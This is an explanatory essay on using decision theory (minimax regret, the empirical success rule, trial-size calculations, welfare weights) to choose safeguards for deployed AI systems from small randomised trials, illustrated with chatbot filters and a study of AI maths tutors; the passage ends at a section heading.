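# Choosing AI deployment safeguards from trial data

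## What does it mean to choose a safeguard from trial data?

A safeguard is any measure that a developer adds to a deployed AI system to reduce harm. Examples include filters that block certain requests, approval steps before an AI agent acts, restricted modes, and special instructions for younger users. Most safeguards have drawbacks. A filter for dangerous requests also blocks some legitimate ones (false blocks) and misses some dangerous ones (the share it misses is its miss rate). Developers and regulators often have to choose a safeguard using only a small amount of test data.

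Statisticians and economists have studied this kind of decision for decades under the name "treatment choice". In their usual example, a doctor must pick one of two treatments after a trial with a few hundred patients. Much of the theory also applies when the treatments are safeguards and the patients are users. It addresses which option to choose given the evidence, rather than whether the evidence proves that a treatment works.

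Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It can launch with a light filter, which blocks only the most blatant requests for help with poisoning. It can launch with a strict filter, which blocks anything that mentions a dangerous dose. Or it can decide not to launch. The company has tried both filters on a few hundred people for two weeks. (Each filter is then an "arm" of the trial, and a version with no filter would be another.)

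Three things make the choice hard. With so few conversations, a difference of two or three harmful answers between the filters may be luck. People also disagree about how many refusals to worried parents outweigh one harmful answer. And if the pilot users could change the filter in their settings, those on the strict filter were probably more cautious to begin with, so differences between the two groups could come partly from the users rather than the filters.

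### Potential outcomes

Suppose a nurse asks the chatbot how much of a sedative is dangerous. The chatbot answers under the light filter but refuses under the strict one, and the nurse might then give up, rephrase the question, or go to a website with weaker safeguards. Statisticians call what happens to the nurse under each filter a potential outcome, and write the two outcomes as $y(\text{light})$ and $y(\text{strict})$. The effect of the strict filter on the nurse is the difference between them.

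Nobody sees that difference, because the nurse asked the question once, under one filter, and the outcome under the other is counterfactual. Randomising does not change this. Dominitz and Manski point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the counterfactual outcome is missing both in a clinical trial and in an A/B test, the technology industry's name for a randomised trial on live users. Software partly gets around the problem, because the company can run the nurse's question through both filters afterwards and learn whether each would have blocked it. But the company cannot find out what the nurse would have done next under the other filter, and the nurse's next step after a refusal is a large part of the outcome.

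Randomising allows a fair comparison of averages. If the company assigns filters at random, the two groups are alike except for chance differences, so the average outcome in one group is a reasonable estimate of what the other group's average would have been under the same filter. This holds only for an ideal trial, which Dominitz and Manski call rare in practice because people drop out or do not keep to their assigned option. If the strict filter annoys one user in ten so much that they leave, a trial twice as large would still be missing outcomes for a tenth of the users assigned to that filter.

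### Welfare and states of nature

To compare options, the company needs a welfare function, a rule that combines all the good and bad outcomes of an option into one number to maximize. Medical research often doesn't use one. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause serious bleeding. Trials of such drugs have usually made stroke the primary outcome and bleeding a secondary one. Manski would instead list the four possible outcomes for a patient (neither, stroke only, bleeding only, both), assign a value to each, and weight the values by their probabilities. The same problem arises when a developer announces that a filter halved the number of harmful answers but reports the false blocks only in an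 appendix.

The company must also list what it does not know, which is how often people try to misuse the chatbot and each filter's miss rate and false-block rate. A state of nature is one possible combination of these facts, and the state space is the list of all the states that the company considers possible. Drawing up this list takes judgement, and Dominitz and Manski see this step as requiring much of the intelligence in decision making. If the list is too short, some options look worthless when they are not, and if it is too long, the company ignores knowledge it has.

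An invented example with two states illustrates the definitions. Misuse is either rare or common, where common means three times as frequent. Under the light filter, useful answers are worth 19 points, and misuse does 9 points of harm if it is rare and 27 if it is common. Under the strict filter, useful answers are worth 11 points, and misuse does 4 or 12 points of harm. Not launching scores zero in both states. The welfare columns below show usefulness minus harm.

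| Option | Welfare if misuse is rare | Welfare if misuse is common | Regret if rare | Regret if common | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light filter | 10 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Strict filter | 7 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| No launch | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

These numbers depend on a value judgement about how bad misuse is. If each harm counted double, the strict filter would beat the light one by 3 points to 1, even when misuse is rare.

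### Three criteria, three answers

An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, and there is no reason to choose a dominated option. A slower version of the strict filter, worth 6 and −2, would be dominated. None of the three options in the table is, though the light filter would dominate the other two if the company had left common misuse off its list. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, writes that rejecting dominated options is almost universally accepted, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest.

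One approach is to assign a probability to each state and choose the option with the highest expected welfare, which is the probability-weighted average of its welfare across the states. If the company believes there is a 10% chance that misuse is common, the light filter has an expected welfare of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−8) = 8.2. The strict filter scores 6.2 and not launching scores 0, so the company launches with the light filter. If the probability of common misuse is $p$, expected welfare is $10 - 18p$ for the light filter and $7 - 8p$ for the strict filter. The light filter is therefore best when $p$ is below 30%, the strict filter is best between 30% and 87.5%, and not launching is best above 87.5%.

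This is the Bayesian approach, and it works well for a company that has good reasons for its 10%. For a new product, there may be little evidence to support any figure. A team that cannot say whether the chance is 10% or 40% gets a different answer from each. Manski accepts that the approach may be compelling when the probabilities are credible, but notes that its advocates have long struggled to explain where credible probabilities should come from.

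Two other criteria don't use probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible welfare is highest, $\max_c \min_s w(c,s)$, where $w(c,s)$ is the welfare of option $c$ in state $s$. The worst cases in the table are −8, −1 and 0, so the company does not launch. Welfare in the good state does not affect this choice. Even if the strict filter were worth 7,000 points when misuse is rare, the company would not launch, because the filter's worst case would still be −1.

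Minimax regret starts from a different quantity. The regret of an option in a given state is the welfare it loses compared with the best option available in that state:

$$\text{regret}(c,s) = \max_d w(d,s) - w(c,s).$$

If misuse is rare, the best the company can do is 10, so the strict filter has a regret of 3 and not launching has a regret of 10. If misuse is common, the best is 0, and the light filter has a regret of 8. The criterion is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 8 for the light filter, 3 for the strict filter and 10 for not launching, so the company launches with the strict filter. The strict filter isn't the best option in either state, but it is within 3 of the best result in both.

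People sometimes confuse maximin and minimax regret, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. For example, they agree when the best attainable welfare is the same in every state, because regret is then that constant minus welfare. In the table, the best attainable welfare is 10 in one state and 0 in the other, and maximin ignores this difference.

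The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret can rank two options differently depending on which other options are available. Suppose the company also considers launching with no filter, worth 16 points if misuse is rare and −20 if it is common. The best attainable welfare with rare misuse is now 16, so the strict filter's largest regret rises from 3 to 9. The light filter's stays at 8, and the unfiltered version's is 20. The company therefore switches from the strict filter to the light one because of a fourth option that it does not take. Neither expected welfare nor maximin can produce this reversal, since both score each option by itself. The statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret, thought the effect less strange for a group than for one person, because some members may want the new option and a fair compromise can shift once it is available.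 Still, anyone who uses the criterion ought to say which options they compared and why they chose those.

### Rules fixed before the data

So far the company has chosen without looking at its pilot data. It can use the data by following a decision rule, which is a plan, fixed before anyone sees the results, that specifies which option to choose for each possible result.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pilot ends either with a warning (say, three or more harmful answers) or without one. The chance of a warning is 80% if misuse is common and 10% if it is rare. With three options for each result, there are nine possible plans, leaving aside those that choose at random. One plan is to launch with the light filter if there is no warning and otherwise not to launch. When misuse is rare, a warning prevents the launch 10% of the time and loses 10 points, an average loss of 1 point.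 When misuse is common, there is no warning 20% of the time, and launching with the light filter then loses 8 points, an average of 1.6. These averages over repeated samples are the plan's regret. Its largest regret is 1.6, the lowest of the nine plans. Launching with the strict filter whatever the pilot shows has a largest regret of 3, so using even a crude pilot roughly halves the worst average loss.

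Manski expresses regret as the probability of choosing the wrong option times the size of the resulting loss. A frequent mistake with a small loss can therefore count the same as a rare mistake with a large one. Working out the best way to turn a small trial's results into a choice is a subject in itself when there are many possible results and many states.

Maximin chooses the plan with the best worst case. Here that plan is never to launch, whatever the pilot shows, because every plan that ever leads to a launch loses something on average when misuse is common. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, derives the same result for a new drug. A maximin planner keeps the existing drug, no matter how well the trial goes, as long as the new one might be worse. This seems to me, and to most who write on the subject, a serious defect for a company that is paying for a trial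 in order to learn from it.

Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, stresses that a bound on regret is a guarantee about the method used to reach a recommendation. This matters to anyone who must defend one particular decision, because the bound covers the average over all the samples the company might have drawn, and the one it did draw may have been unlucky. Opocher also suggests interpreting the largest regret as the most a policymaker should expect to pay if they had to compensate everyone who received the wrong option for what they lost.

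### From Wald to Manski

The theory goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In a 1939 paper and then in the book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald treated the use of data as a choice among decision rules and proposed to judge each rule by its average performance over repeated samples. For cases with no credible probabilities, Wald thought it reasonable to guard against the worst case. Savage reviewed the book in 1951, called that approach "ultra-pessimistic", and proposed minimax regret instead. A decade of rapid work followed, but by the 1960s the field had lost momentum outside its Bayesian branch. Manski suspects that the mathematics was too hard and that statisticians had turned to estimation and hypothesis testing. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) revived the field by applying minimax regret to a planner who must choose treatments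 for a varied population using data from a randomised experiment. Opocher dates the modern literature from that article.

Published uses of these methods on AI safeguards are few and recent. *agent-risk* (2026) addresses a problem close to the chatbot company's. It gives conditions under which a developer can approve a change to a deployed AI agent from existing logs, and shows when the developer needs fresh runs. Other papers use minimax regret for related purposes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses it to choose a rule for safety spending across thirteen possible states of the technology, measuring regret in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies it to training AI agents. Neither compares safeguards in a trial. Developers who publish test data on a safeguard rarely include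 this kind of decision analysis, so a reader who wants one usually has to calculate it from the published figures.

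## How should one choose after a small randomised trial?

Suppose the chatbot company assigns its two filters at random, 50 users to each. It has settled on a welfare function and, to keep the arithmetic simple, scores each user 1 if things went well on balance and 0 if they did not. The light filter scores 41 out of 50 and the strict filter 38. Chance can easily produce a gap of three users, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the company still has to launch with one of the filters.

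The empirical success rule is to choose the arm with the higher average outcome in the trial, whether or not the difference is significant, and to toss a coin if the arms tie. In this trial, that arm is the light filter. The argument for acting on a difference that may be noise rests on a calculation of how much welfare one can lose by following the rule.

### The regret of following the data

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in average welfare between the two filters, and let $s$ be the standard error of the trial's estimate of $\Delta$, which is the typical size of the estimate's chance error. With more than a few dozen users, the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on $\Delta$. The size of the true difference, measured in standard errors, is $t = |\Delta|/s$.

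The company picks the wrong filter when the chance error is large enough to flip the sign of the estimate. The probability of this is $\Phi(-t)$, the share of a bell curve that lies more than $t$ standard deviations below its centre. The mistake costs $|\Delta| = ts$ per user, so

$$\text{regret} = s \cdot t\,\Phi(-t).$$

If the filters differ by only a tenth of a standard error, the company chooses the worse one 46% of the time, but each mistake matters little, so its regret (the average loss from choosing wrongly) is 0.046 standard errors. If they differ by three standard errors, a mistake is more serious but happens only about once in 740 trials, and regret is 0.004. Regret is highest when the filters differ by about 0.75 standard errors. The company then chooses wrongly 23% of the time, and its regret is 0.17 standard errors.

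No rule has a smaller maximum regret than choosing the filter that did better in the trial. Suppose a fair coin decides which filter is better, and the gap between them is always 0.75 standard errors. The data are then the only reason to prefer either filter, so following the data gives the lowest possible average regret, 0.17 standard errors. Any other rule has a higher average over the two cases, so its regret exceeds 0.17 in at least one of them.

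Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, avoided the normal approximation. When outcomes are 0 or 1 and the arms are of equal size, the empirical success rule with ties split evenly is exactly the minimax-regret rule, however small the trial. For example, with one user on each filter, the company picks the better filter with probability $(1+|\Delta|)/2$. Its regret is $|\Delta|(1-|\Delta|)/2$, which is at most 1/8. Tossing a coin without any trial has a regret of up to 1/2.

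### Waiting for significance

The usual alternative is to treat one option as the status quo and replace it only if another does significantly better. Suppose the strict filter is already in place, and the company will switch to the light one only after a one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires an estimate at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the light filter is better by $t$ standard errors, the company fails to adopt it with probability $\Phi(1.645 - t)$, and its regret is $s \cdot t\,\Phi(1.645 - t)$. Regret is highest when the light filter is better by about 1.45 standard errors. The company then fails to adopt it 58% of the time, and its regret is 0.84 standard errors, about five times the maximum under the empirical success rule.

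In exchange, the test strongly protects the company against the opposite mistake. If the light filter is actually worse, the largest regret is only 0.008 standard errors. Manski objects that the theory of testing doesn't justify this asymmetry. The conventional limits are a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment and a 10–20% chance of missing a useful one, regardless of how much each mistake would reduce welfare. The standard theory is also hard to extend to trials with more than two arms.

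With safeguards, the asymmetry can favour either having the safeguard or going without it. Under the 5% rule, a company that tests adding a filter will lean towards having none, and a company that tests removing its filter will lean towards keeping it, even if the filter prevents the same amount of harm in both cases.

Manski's example from medicine is an early COVID-19 treatment trial in which doctors in China randomised 199 patients with severe disease. Of the 99 who received the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received standard care alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more. Because the interval included zero, the doctors reported that they had observed no benefit, and American treatment guidelines later called the findings negative. Manski argues that zero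 has no special status among the values in such an interval, and that there was no good reason to favour standard care by default for a new disease.

Someone applying the empirical success rule to deaths alone would have chosen the drugs. RECOVERY, a far larger British trial, later showed that they did not reduce deaths. Choosing them would therefore have been a mistake if they had any side effects, but it would not have caused many deaths. The rule leads to the wrong choice most often when the options are nearly equal, and choosing the worse one then does little harm.

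### How many users a trial needs

These formulas also tell a company how large a trial to run. For outcomes of 0 or 1 and an equal split, the standard error is largest when about half the users in each arm do well. With $N$ users in all it is then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1/4}{N/2} + \frac{1/4}{N/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The largest regret is therefore about $0.17/\sqrt{N}$ under the empirical success rule and $0.84/\sqrt{N}$ under the 5% test. To reduce it to 0.01, which is one good outcome lost per hundred users, the company needs $(0.17/0.01)^2 \approx 290$ users under the first rule and about 7,000 under the second.

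Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, computed the exact figures without the normal approximation. They searched over all possible pairs of success rates for the smallest trial that keeps regret within a chosen limit:

| Largest regret allowed | Users per arm, empirical success rule | Users per arm, 5% test | Users per arm, 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
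| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 | 879 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 79 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

The first row gives totals of 290 and 6,976, so the approximation is very good.

Most trial designers choose a sample size by statistical power, the chance of a significant result if the true effect is a given size. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, call power "at most loosely connected to effective treatment choice". A trial needs 309 users per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% level. If the true difference is 10 points, the test misses it 20% of the time, and regret is 0.02. But regret is largest, at 0.034, when the true difference is about 6 points, which the test misses more than half the time. With the same 618 users, the empirical success rule would keep regret below 0.007.

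The saving can be large. A melanoma trial called MSLT-II enrolled 1,939 patients to compare removing lymph nodes with monitoring them. Its designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which amounts to a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski reports a recalculation that keeps the same limit on regret but also deducts a fifth of a patient's welfare for lymphoedema, a chronic swelling that the surgery can cause. On that basis, 488 patients would have been enough.

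With 290 users, the standard error of the estimated difference can be as large as 6 percentage points, so the company would know which filter to launch but have little idea how much better it was. The tolerance must also suit the outcome. A regret of 0.01 is small when the outcome is whether a conversation went well, but too large to be a useful guarantee when the outcome is a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

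### A real study with 45 users

Studies of AI safeguards on real users are often even smaller. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each answer from a chatbot. The extension flags problems such as flattery, overconfidence or invented facts, but doesn't change the answer. Of the 419 people who began the eligibility survey, 134 qualified, and 45 installed the extension and completed both weeks of the study.

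All 45 users spent the first week with the flags hidden and the second week with them visible, so nobody was assigned at random. Nearly all reported being more aware of possible AI harms afterwards, though this did not clearly change how they used the chatbots. Elangovan and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute differences between the weeks solely to the tool. Users may have brought different tasks to the chatbot in the second week. They could also earn up to $40 extra by giving feedback on the flags, which gave them a financial reason to pay attention.

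For choosing a safeguard, the lack of randomisation was a bigger weakness than the number of users. If the researchers had randomly given about half of the 45 users visible flags and scored each user 0 or 1, the largest regret would have been about 0.17/√45, or 2.5 percentage points, for the empirical success rule and about 12.5 points for the 5% test. Randomly choosing which users saw the flags in the first week and which in the second would have added little to the study's cost. The 6,674 chatbot answers that the extension checked do not count as a larger sample, because answers to the same person tend to resemble each other.

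The 45 users may also not represent everyone who would be offered the extension. Manski and Tetenov consider a trial that leaves out a known fraction of the people who will later receive the treatment. If those people could respond in any way, the bound on regret rises by that fraction multiplied by the range of possible outcomes. Two-thirds of the eligible people did not complete this study. A developer who wanted to offer the extension to all such people would need some reason to think that those who did not complete the study resemble those who did.

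### Unequal arms and longer lists

The empirical success rule does much worse when one arm is tiny. Suppose the company puts 99 users on the old filter and one on a new one. The new filter's average is either 0% or 100%, and the company adopts it almost whenever that one user does well. If the old filter works for 95% of users and the new one for 60%, the company adopts the worse filter about 60% of the time. Each time, that lowers the success rate by 35 percentage points, so the regret is 0.21. With 50 users on each filter, regret would never exceed about 0.017.

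Stoye found that in very small trials and under some designs, the minimax-regret rule differs considerably from the empirical success rule. When the arms are unequal in size, the rule usually has no known formula, so economists approximate it by computer. One approach treats the problem as a game in which a planner picks a rule and an opponent picks the state of nature, and adapts a 1951 iterative method for solving games. The computation grows quickly with the number of users, options and possible states. A company that can still design its trial can avoid most of this computation by making the arms equal in size.

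For trials with more than two arms, Manski and Tetenov provide simple upper bounds on the regret of picking the arm with the best average. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and $n$ users per arm, the bound is $0.43/\sqrt{n}$ with two arms, $0.86/\sqrt{n}$ with three and $1.09/\sqrt{n}$ with four. A company comparing four filters could guarantee a regret of at most 0.05 with about 475 users on each. Far fewer would probably be enough, since in the two-arm case with outcomes of 0 or 1, the bound gives a sample size roughly ten times that of the exact calculation.

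### Reasons for a higher bar

A tester may still want stronger evidence than a bare majority of good outcomes, perhaps because adopting a bad safeguard seems worse than missing a good one, even when the welfare lost is the same. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) gives the regret from these two errors different weights. The tester then raises the threshold for adoption until the largest weighted regret from adopting a bad safeguard equals the largest from missing a good one.

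Under a 5% test, the largest regret is 0.84 standard errors for missing a good newcomer and 0.008 for adopting a bad one, so the test is justified only if the tester weights the second about 102 times as heavily as the first. Few people would choose such a weight on reflection. A tester who considered wrongful adoption ten times as bad would adopt the newcomer once its lead reached about 0.85 standard errors, a significance level of roughly 20%. The welfare function should already count the harm a bad safeguard does, so any extra weight has to represent something else, such as the difficulty of reversing the decision.

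Regulators may require statistical significance for a different reason, to deter firms from bringing bad products to trial. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, considers a firm that knows how good its product is and decides whether to pay for a trial. If the trial costs $c$ and approval is worth $b$ to the firm, testing a worthless product is profitable only when its chance of approval exceeds $c/b$. A regulator can remove that profit by setting the significance level at $c/b$. For a typical drug, Tetenov puts the cost of final-stage trials at $119 million and the value of approval at $802 million, so the level is 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, it is 2.7%.

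By the same reasoning, a regulator would be stricter with software, because online trials are cheap. If a vendor could spend $50,000 on a trial of its filter and earn $5 million from approval, the significance level would be 1%. But the argument depends on a self-interested party bringing the evidence, so it gives a developer no reason to apply a strict test when choosing between two filters for its own product.

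Sometimes the tester can also postpone the decision and run a second trial. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) adds this option and includes the cost of the second trial in regret. The minimax-regret plan is to adopt the new safeguard if its estimated advantage is more than $\tau$ standard errors above zero, reject it if the estimate is more than $\tau$ standard errors below zero, and collect more data in between. $\tau$ should be higher when the second trial is cheaper. If more data is prohibitively expensive, $\tau$ falls to zero and the plan becomes the empirical success rule.

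A cut-off of 1.96 standard errors is right only if more data are extremely cheap. A second trial as precise as the first would have to cost at most 0.15% of a standard error per future user. In the 100-user trial of the two filters, the standard error is about 0.08, so the limit is 0.00012 of a good outcome per future user. For a company that expects a million users, that is the value of 120 good outcomes. If a second trial would cost more than this, the cut-off should be lower.

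Epanomeritakis and Viviano suggest that researchers report the break-even cost, which they call the A-value. If another trial would cost less than the A-value, more data are worth collecting. They applied this to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a $500,000 follow-up study, and found that only three programmes justified the follow-up. Their calculation treats the cost of waiting as fixed and ignores any benefit that people forgo in the meantime. That is reasonable for a policy that will run for decades, but if a company will replace a chatbot filter in six months, the delay is a reason to decide sooner.

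### Splitting the users

A single user's outcome can reverse the choice made by the empirical success rule. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) gives an example in which a trial of a new treatment produces 100 successes, each worth +1, and 99 failures, each worth −1, while the status quo is worth zero. The rule gives the treatment to everyone. If one success had been a failure, it would have given the treatment to nobody.

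One proposal is to minimise average squared regret instead of average regret. Mean square regret equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of regret, so it penalises rules whose results depend heavily on the luck of the sample. It also makes splitting users between filters more attractive. Suppose that, after the trial, the company has an even chance of picking the better of two filters, and giving everyone the worse one would lose 10 points. Choosing one filter for everyone gives an average regret of 5 and an average squared regret of 50. Giving each filter to half the users always loses 5 points, so average regret is still 5 but average squared regret falls to 25.

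For a newcomer whose estimated advantage is $z$ standard errors, the share of users who should get it under the minimax version of this criterion is

$$\frac{e^{2.46z}}{e^{2.46z} + 1}.$$

In the example, 54% of people get the treatment, and 46% would get it if one success became a failure. If the treatment's observed advantage were one standard error, 92% would get it, and at 1.645 standard errors, the bar for a 5% test, 98% would. The share also equals the probability that a Bayesian would give to the treatment being better than the status quo after seeing the trial, having begun by thinking it equally likely to be 1.23 standard errors better or worse.

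Kitagawa and colleagues simulated a case in which the treatment's true advantage is one standard error. Regret averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.37 under the empirical success rule, and 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.27 under their rule. Whether the steadier results justify the higher average regret depends on how much the decision maker minds an unlucky sample. An AI company that splits its users between filters would also have to explain to them why some have weaker protection than others. But if it assigns the split at random, it can keep learning from it and move everyone to the better filter later.

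(Fractional adoption can also be the best choice under ordinary regret, when even unlimited data would not show which option is better.)

### Worst cases and extra options

For a balanced trial with two arms, the worst case that minimax reasoning prepares for is quite ordinary. In the 100-user trial, it is a true gap of about 6 points between the filters, which is also the gap the company observed. The criticism that minimax reasoning prepares for situations that will never occur therefore doesn't fit this kind of trial. It fits other cases better, since Opocher notes that proofs in this field often rely on extreme states that would be implausible in most real settings.

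The objection is stronger against the trial sizes. The figure of 290 users allows for the possibility that about half the users in each arm do well. A company that knows from experience that about 80% of conversations go well under either filter would need only roughly 185 users, because there is less random variation. The company can exclude states it considers impossible, as long as it does so before the trial and gives its reasons. Opocher also suggests recalculating the worst case after the trial, using only the states that remain plausible given the data.

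A developer can also use prior knowledge more directly. For decisions about whether to collect more data, Epanomeritakis and Viviano describe a compromise between the minimax-regret threshold and the threshold of a Bayesian with a given prior. Giving the Bayesian threshold a weight of 30% secures at least 30% of the improvement that the Bayesian rule offers when the prior is right, and adds at most 30% of that rule's extra worst-case regret. This seems sensible for a developer who has tested many similar filters but only partly trusts that experience.

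Chernoff objected that an option nobody picks can change the choice between two others, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Suppose safeguard X is worth 6 if misuse is rare and 0 if it is common, while safeguard Y is worth 3 if misuse is rare and 4 if it is common. The largest regret is 4 for X and 3 for Y, so minimax regret selects Y. If we add a safeguard Z, worth 10 if misuse is rare and −5 if it is common, the largest regrets become 4 for X, 7 for Y and 9 for Z, so minimax regret selects X.

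The empirical success rule does not have this problem. If a company picks the arm with the highest average in its trial, a third arm that does worse than the first two will never change its choice between them. But adding an arm does change the upper limit on regret that the company can guarantee, and so the number of users it should recruit.

Much of the reversal also comes from requiring that everyone get the same safeguard. Suppose the company may instead split its users at random between safeguards. With only X and Y available, the split with the smallest maximum regret gives Y to 57% of users and X to the rest. When Z is also available, it gives Y to 56% and Z to the rest. No one gets X, because the second split is slightly better than X whether misuse is rare or common. Adding Z therefore barely changes the share of users who get Y, and it no longer switches the choice from Y to X.

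The choice still depends on which options are on the list, and that matters most when whoever writes the list has a stake in the result. If a regulator must approve a single safeguard for everyone, a vendor selling X has an interest in keeping Z on the list, even if no company would ever deploy Z. The regulator can guard against this by fixing the list before the trial and including only options that someone would deploy.

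## What if people disagree about how to weigh benefits against harms?

The chatbot company in the earlier examples chose a welfare function before it ran its trial, but people often disagree about which welfare function to use. A parent and a product manager can accept every figure in a report on a filter and still want different filters. A larger trial would not resolve their disagreement, because one of them minds harmful answers more than the other does.

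A study of AI tutors in a Turkish high school is a good test case because one of the tutors improved one outcome and worsened another. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some mathematics students an ordinary chatbot, others a chatbot with safeguards, and the rest no AI.

### Two tutors and a control group

The trial ran in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes, laptops or AI. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, connected to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable model.

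The remaining classes had the same chat window with two safeguards. For each problem, teachers wrote the correct solution and the mistakes students often make, and the researchers put both into the model's hidden instructions. The instructions also told the model to give hints but not the answer.

Every student in a class had the same tool. The school had already placed students in classes at random, except in honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out, so the groups are comparable. But classmates share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together, so the trial is less precise than one that randomised each student separately. The standard errors below allow for this and come from the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The 95% intervals come from Donohue and Christensen (2024), who later re-ran the main analysis on the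 original researchers' data in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning: A Simulated Randomized Control Trial*.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (average) | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unguarded tutor (change) | +13.7, standard error 3.1 (7.6 to 19.8) | −5.4, standard error 2.2 (−9.8 to −1.0) |
| Guarded tutor (change) | +36.1, standard error 3.2 (29.9 to 42.3) | −0.4, standard error 1.3 (−3.1 to 2.2) |

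Compared with students who had no AI, students with the unguarded tutor scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam.

### A tutor that wins on both counts

Let $w$ be the weight on practice scores and $1-w$ the weight on exam scores. Scores with the guarded tutor were 22.4 points higher than with the unguarded one in practice and 5.0 points higher in the exam, so its weighted total is higher for every $w$ from 0 to 1. A school choosing between the two doesn't need to agree on $w$. This is dominance again, with weights in place of states of nature, and it is worth checking for before debating values.

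There is still a small chance that the true ranking is the reverse, because the 5-point exam difference is only about two standard errors. Dominance also holds only for the outcomes someone has counted. Teachers had to write solutions and list common mistakes for 57 practice problems, and a school that counts their time could reasonably prefer the unguarded tutor.

The result may also depend on how often GPT-4 was wrong. When Bastani and colleagues asked the unguarded tutor for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right 51% of the time. The guarded tutor had the solutions in its instructions, so part of its lead on the practice problems came from information that a more accurate model would not need.

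The working paper estimates how each tutor's effect varied with GPT-4's error rate on a problem. Where GPT-4 made no errors, the estimated gain in practice is 36.2 points for the unguarded tutor and 33.7 for the guarded one. The estimated effect on the exam is −3.5 points for the unguarded tutor and +2.9 for the guarded one. The 2.5-point difference in practice could easily be chance, but on these estimates the guarded tutor is no longer better on both measures. Someone who gave practice more than about 72% of the weight would choose the unguarded one. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so a school choosing a tutor today may face this closer trade-off.

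The harm to learning could well persist with better models. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from students using the tutor as a crutch, rather than from the tutor's errors. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, though the versions it discusses, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are now old.

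How students use the AI seems to matter more. In a randomised experiment in higher education, Reyes found that students who had used AI wrote better essays a week later, without help. The improvement was larger among students who had used it to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their short-run gains once they no longer had it. According to gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*, a newer tutor that personalised the problems raised final test scores by that amount in a randomised trial. The unguarded tutor in Turkey lowered exam scores by about 0.19 standard deviations.

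### The break-even weight

A school without the staff to prepare the guarded tutor has to choose between the unguarded tutor and no AI, and neither dominates. Using the percentage changes, the unguarded tutor is better if

$$48w - 17(1-w) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{17}{65} \approx 26\%.$$

People who disagree about the exact weight can still make the same choice if their weights are all above or all below the break-even weight of 26%. If one teacher would give practice 40% of the weight and another 70%, both want the unguarded tutor. Readers can apply their own values if a report gives the break-even weight, but not if it gives only a single overall score, because the score doesn't show what values went into it.

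The break-even weight is uncertain too. If we hold the practice gain at its estimate, the 95% interval for the exam effect gives break-even weights between 6% and 39%. The break-even weight also depends slightly on the units, and is 28% when calculated from raw marks instead of percentages.

When the guarded tutor is compared with no AI, the break-even weight is only about 1%. Even if the true exam loss were the largest in its interval, the break-even weight would be 7%. Nearly everyone who values practice scores at all should therefore prefer the guarded tutor, and someone who cares only about exams has little reason to object to it.

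In this trial, the choice of weight matters far more than sampling error. The standard error of the weighted total is at most 3.1 points for any weight. The formula for the empirical success rule then gives a largest regret of about half a point for following the data. Choosing the unguarded tutor for someone who cares only about exams loses 5.4 points by that person's standards, and choosing no AI for someone who cares only about practice loses 13.7. A bigger trial would reduce the half point but leave the other two losses roughly the same.

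### Minimax regret over the weights

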